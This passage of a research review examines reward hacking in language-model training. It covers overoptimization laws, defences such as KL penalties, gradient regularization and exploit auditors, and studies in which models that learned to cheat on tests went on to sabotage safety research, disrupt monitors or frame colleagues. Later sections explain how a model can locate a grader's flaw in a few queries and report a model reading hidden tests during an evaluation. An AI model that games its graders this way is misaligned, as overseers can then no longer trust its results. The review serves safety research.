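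In these experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the policy from moving as far from its starting point, but did not improve the true reward at a given distance. The researchers warn that this result could depend on the training settings. They also expected that their formulas would not account for deliberate manipulation of the reward model, because the policies of the time were too weak to do it.

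Greenblatt points out that developers can avoid a separate reward model by using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on human comparisons. Gleave suspected that this would only make the problem less visible. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) supports his suspicion. It used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality and found that quality also peaked and then fell under DPO and similar methods. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well.

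### Linear or exponential data

Gao and colleagues also worked out what their formula implies for online repair. Suppose developers retrain the reward model k times, and the policy moves a distance d/k under each version. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total is

R = k · (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Compared with a single reward model, retraining adds βd ln k. The peak moves to d = k e^{α/β − 1}, which is k times as far, and the true reward there is also k times as high. Ten rounds of labels therefore allow ten times the improvement of one. This is Greenblatt's linear case, but the calculation assumes that each new reward model is as accurate around the new policy as the first was around the old one, which is what he needs to show.

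Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, reach a result closer to Gleave's exponential case. In their model, the true quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence, and p the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt, the average gain in quality is at most

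σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

When p = 1 and K does not limit the gain, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ and a million allow at most 5.4σ, so a thousand times more data raises the ceiling by only 38%. The formula also suggests that developers should let the KL limit grow in line with ln(pM), because a tighter limit wastes data and a looser one makes exploitation more likely.

The researchers tested the same form of law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the measure of true quality. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of ln M explained 97–99% of the variation in performance and fitted better than linear or square-root growth.

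However, all these comparisons came from a fixed starting policy, and the proof assumes that developers choose which pairs to compare before they know anything about the responses' quality. Greenblatt's labels are instead collected on new kinds of output as the policy starts producing them. The proof also assumes that each response's quality is independent of the others', so comparing two responses gives no information about similar ones. If graders generalize well from each correction, online repair could avoid the need for an exponential number of comparisons. Still, the results make it unlikely that just collecting more labels on old outputs will be enough.

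### When a small KL divergence is no protection

A KL penalty can also fail when the grader's errors include rare, enormous ones. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X the grader's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally,

e^{tx} Pr(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

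If the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, there is provably a policy with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If errors in the reward cause the heavy tail and true quality is light-tailed, that policy may be no better than the starting policy.

The proof constructs a policy that makes extreme outputs slightly more common. Suppose the policy needs to raise its average reward by 10. It can give answers with an error above 1,000 in 1 of every 100 cases, or above a million in 1 of every 100,000. The table gives the approximate KL divergence for each choice.

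| Chance of an error above x | Error above 1,000 in 1% of answers | Error above 1 million in 0.001% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1/x² (heavy tail) | 0.08 nats | 0.00015 nats |
| e⁻ˣ (light tail) | 9.9 nats | 10 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can raise its average reward by relying on rarer and larger errors, which shrinks the penalty almost to zero. At least 99% of its answers stay the same and true quality barely changes, although the reward is much higher. With the light tail, the penalty stays near 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality grows without limit as developers relax the penalty.

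The heavy-tail result is that such a policy exists, but the researchers don't claim that training would usually find it. Such a policy can't exist if scores have a maximum, as with a pass/fail test. But a maximum score only rules out unlimited errors, and the judge that accepted a lone brace had a bounded score.

The researchers also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored random token strings with both models and 16,000 language model outputs with one. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, though one set of random strings was ambiguous. They then used a gradient-based search to find high-scoring strings. The starting policy is so unlikely to write the best of these that a policy writing it in 1% of answers would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the starting policy, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

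This is encouraging about those two models, but the tests measured the reward and not the error, and error and quality are probably not independent in practice. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does. The result means that a low KL divergence is not evidence of on-policy robustness. Developers who rely on that robustness have to check the outputs, and an exploit in one answer per 100,000 is easy to miss.

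### Restraint without staying close to the start

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, restrain the policy in a different way. They reason that true quality should change little between similar answers. If a tiny change to an answer sends the score sharply up, the grader is probably wrong. Training should therefore prefer regions where the score is flat. With J(θ) for the expected score as before, they maximise

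J(θ) − (γ/2) ‖∇J(θ)‖²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. It discourages the policy from settling where a small change in its weights would change its score a great deal, but lets it move any distance from its starting point.

The table shows results for small Qwen models. The win rate is the share of their responses that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference response, after the models were trained with a reward model that had learned from GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences. The other columns show the models' true accuracy on school math problems after training with a language-model judge that had access to the correct answers.

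| Training | Win rate, 3 billion parameters | Accuracy, 0.5 billion | Accuracy, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No restraint | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without restraint, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost almost all of its ability to solve the problems. In the smaller model's runs, the policy added brackets and made-up formatting tags that fooled the judge. The gradient norm also rose as the exploitation began, so developers might be able to use it as an early warning.

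In a separate summarization experiment, the researchers kept the KL penalty but repeatedly reset its reference point to the current policy. This raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate to 78.1%, from 62.2% with a fixed reference. Weakening the ordinary penalty didn't produce the same gain. Both methods fit Greenblatt's first premise well, because their success didn't depend particularly on the starting policy or on worst-case inputs. The policy could move a long way as long as it stayed where the grader was accurate.

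The method detects sharp errors, but a grader can also be wrong over a broad, flat region. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty could make exploitation worse in that case. Yue and Vance's judge, which accepted many ordinary wrong answers, might be such a grader. The theory also assumes that outputs vary continuously, which is not true of text, and the experiments used small models.

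### Searching for exploits before the policy finds them

Beigi and colleagues don't wait for an exploit to appear in ordinary training. They first train a model called the Hacker to raise a frozen reward model's score while avoiding detection. A small network called the Auditor learns to detect its exploits from the reward model's internal activations. In ordinary training, the policy then receives

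s(x) · A(x)^γ,

where A(x) is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that a response is genuine, and γ, usually 2 or 3, sets how severely doubt reduces the reward.

The activations contain information missing from the score. The Auditor gave an average probability of 0.89 to 500 genuine responses and 0.21 to 500 exploits, although the two groups had almost equal scores. The table compares several defences for Llama-3.1-8B. In the programming task, cheating means writing code that games the visible tests, and the last column shows the share of hidden tests passed.

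| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Cheating on code | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| No defence | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The KL penalty reduced exploitation but also made the policy less helpful, as one would expect from a restraint that applies to every output. The Auditor left most genuine responses alone and kept nearly all of the gain in helpfulness. It was useful despite being far from robust in the worst case, misclassifying between 4% and 9% of responses depending on the task and the kind of mistake.

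The researchers say the Auditor beats retraining because it acts throughout training, whereas a policy can eventually work around a single repair. But the Auditor is also frozen during that training, so its advantage may come from reading the activations instead. The policy still cheated at a rate of 18.4% on the programming task, so even this defence did not achieve on-policy robustness there. The results also weaken the idea that ordinary labels will supply every correction needed, since the training data came from a deliberate search for exploits.

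### Repairing both models together

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repairs the reward model and the policy in one process. A third model combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a harmful request, then writes a harmful answer and a safe one. The system tests whether the policy responds harmfully and whether the reward model overrates harmful text, and it searches more often among combinations that exposed either failure. It retrains the reward model first, so that the policy trains on scores from the repaired model rather than the flawed one.

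The repair used 4,000 examples and raised a 1.7-billion-parameter policy's share of safe responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 75% to 95%. Training both models on 10,800 general safety comparisons instead reached 88%. A second search after the repair exposed a weakness in 4.3% of attempts, down from 63.5%. The whole process took about 13 hours on eight GPUs, which supports Greenblatt's view that repair can be affordable.

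The method also makes repairs that his argument doesn't require. Some of its examples are harmful answers that the reward model overrates but the current policy would not write. Correcting the reward model's scores for these answers may prevent exploits that would otherwise appear later. When the researchers repaired only the policy, using 3,000 successful prompts, the HarmBench figure was 86%. The comparison is imperfect because the data differed, and it doesn't separate the effect of the examples the policy would not write from that of the other repairs to the reward model.

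The fall to 4.3% measures resistance to one kind of search. That search builds single-message requests from a fixed list of components, and Liang and colleagues did not design their training method to stop strings found by gradient attacks. A language-model judge classified responses as harmful or not during the search, and three human experts agreed with 96% of its "unsafe" verdicts on a sample. Many of the remaining failures involved requests where it was unclear whether a helpful answer would do harm. The researchers expect training the policy to refuse all of these would also make it refuse many legitimate requests.

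## What a model learns from being rewarded for exploits

A policy that earns reward by cheating on programming tests might also start to cheat on other tasks, or misbehave where there is no score to gain. The third objection assumes instead that the policy learns only the exploit that was rewarded, so a grader's error does no harm beyond the outputs that trigger it.

### Whether training is an adversary

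Quintin Pope, an AI safety researcher, defends a view close to the third objection. He argues that the laws governing training are not "thinking back", so they are not an adversary. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. A training method that gives an AI system good values 99% of the time doesn't have this problem, because gradient descent won't adapt to defeat it. Pope therefore wants methods that avoid creating hostile systems, and thinks methods that could withstand every hostile system are probably impossible.

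A commenter agreed that training isn't trying to trick anyone, but replied that the model it produces might. Training searches for a program that scores well on the objective and data developers have chosen. The commenter expects most choices of objective and data to fail to produce an aligned system, and so thinks developers need to choose them the way a security researcher would. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be "thinking back" and would warrant adversarial thinking.

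They still disagree about how often training produces such a model. Pope's account of learning implies that the answer depends on the grader. He holds that a learner tends to repeat actions similar to those that earned it reward, and concludes that developers should avoid rewarding bad actions. He concedes that this is hard when the reward comes from a learned model whose exact behaviour its creators don't know. An exploitable grader rewards some bad actions, so the outcome depends largely on which other actions the policy treats as similar to them.

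### An exploit, a skill or a disposition

Suppose a policy earns reward by making its program exit before the tests run. It could learn only that exploit. It could also become better at predicting what the grader will accept, a skill useful for honest work too. Or it could acquire a disposition to look for exploits whenever a grader scores its output. All of these possibilities produce the same exploit on the training problems and so earn the same reward. To tell them apart, developers have to test the policy on exploits it has not practised.

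| What the policy has learned | New exploits when asked to find them | New exploits when given only the task |
|---|---|---|
| One exploit | No better than before | No more use than before |
| Skill at predicting the grader | Finds more | Little or no more use |
| Disposition to seek exploits | Tries harder, but succeeds only as far as its skill allows | Uses the ones it finds |

In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. It fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types, then tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in under 5%. The same examples had given GPT-OSS something like a disposition to use exploits, while Qwen had learned little more than how to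 find them when asked.

Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, so it probably changed their tendencies more than their abilities. The models learned by imitating examples, without a reward from a grader. When EleutherAI instead used reinforcement learning on smaller Qwen models, those models learned to exploit the tests very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to.

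### Knowledge of the grader before exploitation

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for the skill during reinforcement learning. Their main policy, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote programs for competition problems. It earned reward from a weak test suite with three known exploits, while a complete suite measured its true performance.

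At intervals during training, the researchers showed the policy a fixed set of problems with programs submitted as solutions. They asked it whether each program was correct, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and how it could pass despite being wrong. Two language-model judges rated each answer from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of exploits in the fixed set for which the policy scored at least 4 on all three questions.

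The policy started to judge correctness at about step 27, to predict the tests' verdict at about step 47, and to explain the exploits at about step 103. It did not begin to exploit the tests in a quarter or more of its own answers until about step 164. At step 40, its reasoning described 82% of the exploits in the fixed set as correct solutions. By step 200, it described 14% as correct and 74% as wrong.

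The probe score also helped predict later exploitation. Among checkpoints where the policy exploited the tests in under 5% of answers, those with a high probe score reached 37% after 20 more steps, compared with 5% for those with a low score. A developer who monitored only the policy's behaviour at those checkpoints would have seen little difference between the two groups.

| Policy | Probe score | Answers that exploit the tests |
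|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.10 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.62 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.78 | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.82 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion, after a switch to the complete tests | about 0.73 | 3% |

The last row is the clearest case of a model that knows a lot about the exploits but seldom uses them openly. The researchers let the 14-billion-parameter policy exploit the weak tests until step 180, then trained it with the complete tests. Exploitation fell from 40% of answers to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the probe score barely changed. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest probe score of all but exploited the tests less than the other instruction-tuned models, though its rate was still high at 48%. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly suppressed the behaviour.

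Repairing a grader can stop most exploitation without removing the skill behind it. When the researchers restored the weak tests after 80 steps, the policy took only 22 steps to exploit them in a quarter of its answers again, compared with 164 steps the first time. The surviving skill may not explain all of this difference, because the policy was still exploiting the tests in 3% of its answers and so started from a higher rate than it had the first time.

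Intervening on the policy's internal activations gives better evidence that the skill matters. The researchers found a direction for each of the three abilities and removed all three. This cut exploitation by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy without a grader fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. It also increased ordinary failures on the problems, so they don't present it as a fix without side effects.

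The probes mention a limited evaluator and ask for a flaw in it, so a high score shows only that the policy can analyse an exploit when prompted. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that models trained on shortcuts learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and that this can escalate into deception and concealment.

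The evidence for escalation in the probe experiment is a correlation. Across checkpoints, the probe score accounted for 77% of the variation in how often the model gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. The probe score rose about 45 steps before the rate of misaligned answers did, but both rose during training, and the researchers don't claim that one caused the other.

### From exploits to broader misbehaviour

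Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues (2025) first showed it by fine-tuning models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice and asserted that humans should be enslaved, although the training data contained neither.

For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on toy conversations in which an assistant games its evaluation, often on tasks that have nothing to do with computers. Yudelson and Ivanov write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that the models went on to exploit new tasks, including more realistic ones, and that some but not all also became misaligned in other ways.

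OpenAI's results were narrower. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested versions of o3-mini and GPT-4o trained on reward hacking. Neither gave any misaligned answers on the main evaluation. On three more specific tests, both lied about using tools and sabotaged oversight more often, but only GPT-4o invented facts more often.

The best-known result from reinforcement learning comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers trained models in exploitable programming environments taken from the company's real training process. The models learned about the exploits either from hints in the prompt or from synthetic documents, which are invented articles and papers added to the training data. After learning to exploit the tests, the models pretended to share their developers'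 aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research.

Yudelson and Ivanov list three measures that prevented this wider misbehaviour: stopping the reward hacking itself, adding varied safety training based on human feedback, and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that exploiting the tests is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to exploit the tests, but it didn't become misaligned elsewhere.

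Inoculation is a serious problem for the third objection. The grader rewards exploits with or without the inoculation sentence in the prompt, but what the policy learns from the reward depends on whether that sentence is there. To predict how the policy will behave on other prompts, developers therefore need to know both which outputs earned reward and how the policy interpreted the exploit in the context where it was rewarded.

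### Replications and a failure to replicate

Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main effect with Llama 3.3 70B in *Shallow Beliefs*. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and a prompt that described ways to exploit them. They measured misalignment as the average of ten scores, which included blackmail to prevent monitoring and framing a colleague for a legal violation. Misalignment rose as the policy learned to exploit the tests, but not in runs where it never learned to. Policies trained with an inoculation prompt were about as well-behaved as policies that had never learned to exploit anything.

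They then tried to inoculate the model in advance by fine-tuning it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to expose faults in training. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate, but reinforcement learning left it more misaligned than policies without the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five. A model's stated view of exploits is evidently a poor guide to what it will learn from them.

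The UK AI Security Institute found a less consistent effect in March 2026. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce Anthropic's study with openly available models and tools. The table shows how often models misbehaved on three of their tests. It covers some of the most misaligned models that learned from prompt hints, and all runs in which models learned to exploit the tests from documents alone.

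| Model and source of hints | General questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 2.1% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 1.2% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 1.3% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, documents (two runs) | 2.5%, 3.5% | 4%, 10% | 65%, 39% |
| Olmo 32B, documents (two runs) | 2.1%, 2.7% | 9%, 15% | 25%, 15% |

The model that framed a colleague in 65% of trials gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of general questions. The exploits may not have caused all of the misbehaviour. In two of the four models, including Olmo 32B, the documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning. Olmo 7B also became somewhat more misaligned in a control run with no exploits available.

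Inoculation gave no clear benefit in this study, and the highest rates of misalignment on the last two tests came from models with inoculation prompts. Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that low rates of misalignment and wide error bars make this result hard to interpret. They also found that a KL penalty could make a policy's written reasoning misleading, because the policy reasoned as if it were solving the problem and then submitted an exploit. They saw more misalignment without the penalty, though this comparison rests on few runs.

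Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no broad misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on varied programming tasks that could be exploited, without giving them documents or hints about the exploits. Both models learned to exploit the tests, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first. On some tasks it replaced the computer's command program with a dummy that always reported success, which the researchers had not anticipated. Both models also exploited unfamiliar tasks more often than before training. But misaligned answers to general questions stayed at around 1%, and training raised none of the six scores on the tests from Anthropic's study.

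Even the trained models' tendency to seek exploits was limited. They often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped. In one maze task, they could have searched the files for the scoring program and exploited it. They seldom searched, although they succeeded when they did. The researchers think the models learned a set of exploits and a mild preference for using them, rather than a general drive to get reward.

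The researchers also tried to cause misalignment by telling GPT-OSS that exploiting tests was unsafe and completely unacceptable, the opposite of an inoculation prompt. Its exploitation fell briefly and then recovered, with no wider effect. Yet both models became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on examples of bad behaviour. Results from imitation, such as those in *School of Reward Hacks*, may therefore be a poor guide to what the same model learns from reward.

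It isn't clear why the studies disagree. Golechha and colleagues suspected that a wider variety of exploits would cause more misalignment, because a policy couldn't rely on memorising a few tricks. Yudelson and Ivanov used varied tasks and found no such effect. They suggest that variety might instead prevent a model from seeing itself as a cheater. They also consider whether synthetic documents prepare a model to link exploits with malice, but Anthropic found misalignment with prompt hints alone, so the documents can't be necessary.

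### Planted exploits and ordinary training

Most of these experiments made exploits much easier to find than ordinary training would. Jose and Stastny used tests that rejected correct programs, so the policy had few honest ways to earn reward. Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting its models to discover exploits without documents or prompts, which supports the earlier objection that a limited number of samples will miss many flaws. The studies mostly show what can happen once a policy has learned to exploit its grader, and give little evidence of how often policies learn to do so.

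Published results may exaggerate how often exploitation leads to broad misalignment. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's work says that several groups tried to produce such misalignment through reinforcement learning, failed, and never published. If so, the published results can't settle the dispute between Pope and his critic about how often training produces an adversary.

The cheats in Countdown-Code entered the fine-tuning data by accident rather than being planted, and Khalifa and colleagues report that reinforcement learning spread the resulting misbehaviour beyond the original task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a test that uses synthetic documents to change what a model believes its grader prefers, then measures how far the model's behaviour shifts towards those preferences. OpenAI's commercial model o3 increasingly favoured the grader's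 preferences on programming tasks during the reinforcement learning used to improve its capabilities.

In the same work, a version of GPT-OSS 120B trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. Following a grader's preferences is not an exploit, and it can be harmless when the grader is right. But the o3 result suggests that ordinary training can strengthen a general tendency to follow the grader, even when no one plants exploits.

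The evidence that models learn more than narrow habits is therefore strongest for skills, which carried over to new exploits in several experiments. It is weaker for a disposition to seek exploits, which varied between model families, and weakest for broad misalignment, which appeared in some studies and was almost absent in others. The selection claim correctly describes which outputs training reinforces directly, but it doesn't establish that the effects are limited to those outputs.

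A disposition to seek exploits would weaken the reach claim most, because that claim relies on how rarely the policy has produced exploits so far. GPT-OSS 20B practised 13 types of exploit and then used other types without being asked. Measuring how often the original model used those other types would have understated the risk.

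## Search by the trained model while it works

A model can also look for exploits within a single task, while its weights stay fixed. It proposes an output, gets feedback, works out what went wrong and tries again. The feedback might be a score, a judge's comments or the error message from a failed test. Earlier attempts stay in the model's context window (the text it can read as it works), so each new attempt can build on them. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes the growing use of such loops to improve algorithms and other software, and treats reward hacking as one of their central failures.

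A loop may send the grader only tens of queries, while the training runs described earlier drew between 76,800 and 3.7 million samples. Having so few queries protects the grader most when attempts are independent and each has the same small chance of success. But a model that reasons about its grader can use the result of each attempt to choose the next, so the number of queries it needs depends on how much it learns from each one.

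### How few queries can be enough

Suppose a program has to meet 64 requirements, but a faulty grader checks only one of them. The model has learned this but has no evidence about which one. If it submits programs that each meet a single requirement, it will take about 32 tries on average to find the one the grader checks. If it submits a program that meets 32 requirements, the verdict shows which half contains the checked one. Each further test halves the list again, so six tests are always enough (2⁶ = 64), and the model can then ignore the other 63 requirements. With a million requirements, halving takes 20 tests, while one-by-one testing takes about half a million on average.

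The example assumes that every verdict is correct and arrives before the next attempt, that the model can submit several times without anyone stopping it, and that it can test any half of the requirements together. If it could test only one requirement at a time, it would again need about 32 tries.

A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, so no method can be sure of identifying one flaw in 64 with fewer than six verdicts. If a random error reverses a share e of the verdicts, each one carries at most

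1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits. For e = 0.1 this is 0.53, so the model needs about 11 verdicts or more. A grader that returns one of eight scores can reveal up to three bits at a time, and two queries might then be enough. Prior knowledge helps as well. If the model thinks there is an even chance that the grader checks the first requirement in the task description, it needs only about four tests on average. But if the real flaw isn't among the possibilities it considers, no number of tests will identify it.

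Training uses the same verdicts much less efficiently. Lyu and colleagues' policies needed hundreds of rewards before exploitation began, but a model that reads a verdict in its context can act on it in the next attempt.

### Early experiments with feedback loops

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had a language model edit 23 college application essays over five rounds. The same model, with a different prompt, judged each draft, scoring it from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggesting changes. Three people also rated each draft, and nobody rated more than one draft from the same series. GPT-3.5's scores were close to the human scores for the original essays but much higher for the edited ones, and the human scores fell in the last round.

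The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones depended heavily on what the judge saw of the conversation. The scores stayed close when the judge saw each essay by itself, and the gap became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. Pan and colleagues suggest that an author and a judge with the same weights and context misread the rubric in the same way, so the edits drift towards text that both wrongly consider good. If so, a feedback loop can lead a model to exploit a grader's errors even when it isn't looking for them.

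They contrast this with another 2024 experiment, in which a model revised tweets to attract more engagement and the tweets also became more toxic. The score in that experiment didn't measure toxicity, whereas the essay judge inaccurately measured the quality it was scoring.

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, found more deliberate exploitation. Their main task rewarded a model only if it edited a checklist to claim research work that it hadn't done. After each failure, they showed the model its low reward and asked it to reflect on how to do better. GPT-4o mini never cheated in 10,000 separate attempts, but it cheated in 2% of sequences of attempts with reflection in between. For GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, reflection raised the rate from just above zero to as much as 97%. More capable models tended to find the exploit in fewer rounds.

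Extra attempts alone don't explain the result for GPT-4o mini. Zero cases in 10,000 imply, with 95% confidence, a rate below about 0.03%. Even at that rate, ten independent attempts would include a success only about 0.3% of the time. However, the task left no honest way to earn a high reward, and the prompt asked for another approach after every honest answer. On a harder task, where the exploit was to edit the code that computes the reward, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini found it through reflection alone.

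The two studies found opposite trends with capability. GPT-4 inflated its essay scores less than GPT-3.5 did, and the scores humans gave its essays rose in the later rounds, whereas stronger models cheated more on the checklist. One possible reason is that a stronger model was also a better judge of essays, while the checklist task kept the same grader throughout.

Exploits that a model finds through reflection can also enter its training data. McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on its own successful attempts at a series of exploitable tasks. When those attempts came from sequences with reflection, the model later edited its reward code in two of three runs, though very rarely within those runs. It never did so after training on single attempts with the same output budget. That comparison is weak because two of the three single-attempt runs stopped early when the model failed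 to progress to the later tasks.

Even so, reflection could make the limit on training samples much less protective. A policy that cheats in 2% of its sequences produces about five exploits in a training step of 256 sequences. At a rate below 0.03%, a step of 256 single attempts contains fewer than 0.08 exploits on average. In the main mathematics experiment of Lyu and colleagues, no exploit emerged when the starting exposure was below 1.92. Their policy and task were different, but reflection could plausibly move an exploit from well below that level to above it.

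Models can use the same ability to repair a grader's instructions. In Gallego's *Specification Self-Correction*, a model answers under a rubric that may be faulty, criticises its answer, and then corrects the rubric. The method relies on the model to remove flaws that it could have exploited.

### Cheating on capability tests

By 2026, cheating was common enough to distort measurements of what models can do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same basic tools.

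| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate is outside the reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the highest estimate is nearly seven working weeks. The lowest is roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. If it excludes the cheating attempts, it has no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

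Some of this cheating closely resembles the search for the one requirement that counts. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimates show that exploits can greatly inflate a model's results, but not how many queries the model needed or how often it would cheat elsewhere. METR notes that the prompt and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

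### Whether a model has to look for errors

Alex Turner argues against building models that aim for a high evaluation. He imagines two versions of a child whose mother wants him to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, and the other cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. They behave alike at first, but as they become more intelligent, the second notices mistakes in his mother's judgement and chooses plans that exploit them. The first has no reason to choose such plans, because he cares about the work itself.

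Turner is about 95% confident that developers won't train a grader that is secure against a system of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. Turner thinks the common assumption that a plan is easier to evaluate than to devise stops being true when the system devising the plan knows how the grader works and is trying to mislead it. The problem is much milder if the system has only a few possible actions, or if the grader approves only specific plans that people wrote in advance.

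A model that cares about the task could still fall for a plan that someone else designed to deceive it. But if Turner is right that the model wouldn't search for such plans itself, the grader used in training only has to be good enough to produce the right motivation. It doesn't have to withstand every plan the finished model could devise.

Researchers disputed this in an online debate about whether an AI system's safety properties must withstand an adversary. The person who opened the debate thought that if a system wants to break its own safeguards, its developers have already made a serious mistake, and asked where else the adversary could come from. Turner's critics answered that the adversary comes from planning. Suppose an agent is meant to make diamonds but values imitations just as highly. If it searches for the plan it values most, it will choose imitations, because it can make far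 more of them. The result is the same as if an adversary had searched for the error in its values, even though the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone.

Turner's defenders replied that sensible agents don't plan this way. People start from approaches that have worked before and avoid lines of thought likely to mislead them, rather than imagining every possible plan and choosing whichever feels best. Making imitations takes different steps from making diamonds, and training rewarded only the steps that led to diamonds. One defender added that developers trained GPT-3 intensively to predict text, yet it doesn't choose easily predictable text when asked to pick its own training data.

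The critics were not persuaded, because a capable planner also considers methods it has never used. A person who values saving lives may consider uploading minds to computers, which neither evolution nor their own experience has rewarded. Training may teach an agent to avoid some misleading plans, but the critics saw no reason to expect this to carry over to new situations any better than the agent's values do.

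An analogy with image generators made the disagreement more precise. If someone draws 10,000 images from a model trained on faces and keeps the five that a face classifier rates highest, Turner's defenders expect all five to be faces, even though other images would fool the classifier. The critics replied that choosing the best of 10,000 is only about 13 bits of selection (log₂ 10,000), and is safe only if finding a misleading image takes more selection than that. Both sides agreed that a system comparing every possible plan by its score would need a robust scoring method.

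The answer therefore depends on how rare misleading plans are among those a model considers. They can be far more common when the model reasons about its grader. GPT-5.6 Sol's use of submissions to study hidden tests is hard to reconcile with caring only about the task. This doesn't refute Turner, who argues that developers should aim for models that care about the task, not that current training reliably produces them. But until developers can tell which kind of model they have, they can't safely use his argument to justify a weaker grader.

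### How capability widens access

A capable model can often learn more about the grader than developers intended, whereas the objection assumes that developers decide how much access it has. The simplest way is to read the grader's code. A competent programmer can often see from a test suite which wrong programs it will accept, without gradients or queries. A model doesn't always take the opportunity, though, as Yudelson and Ivanov's maze task showed.

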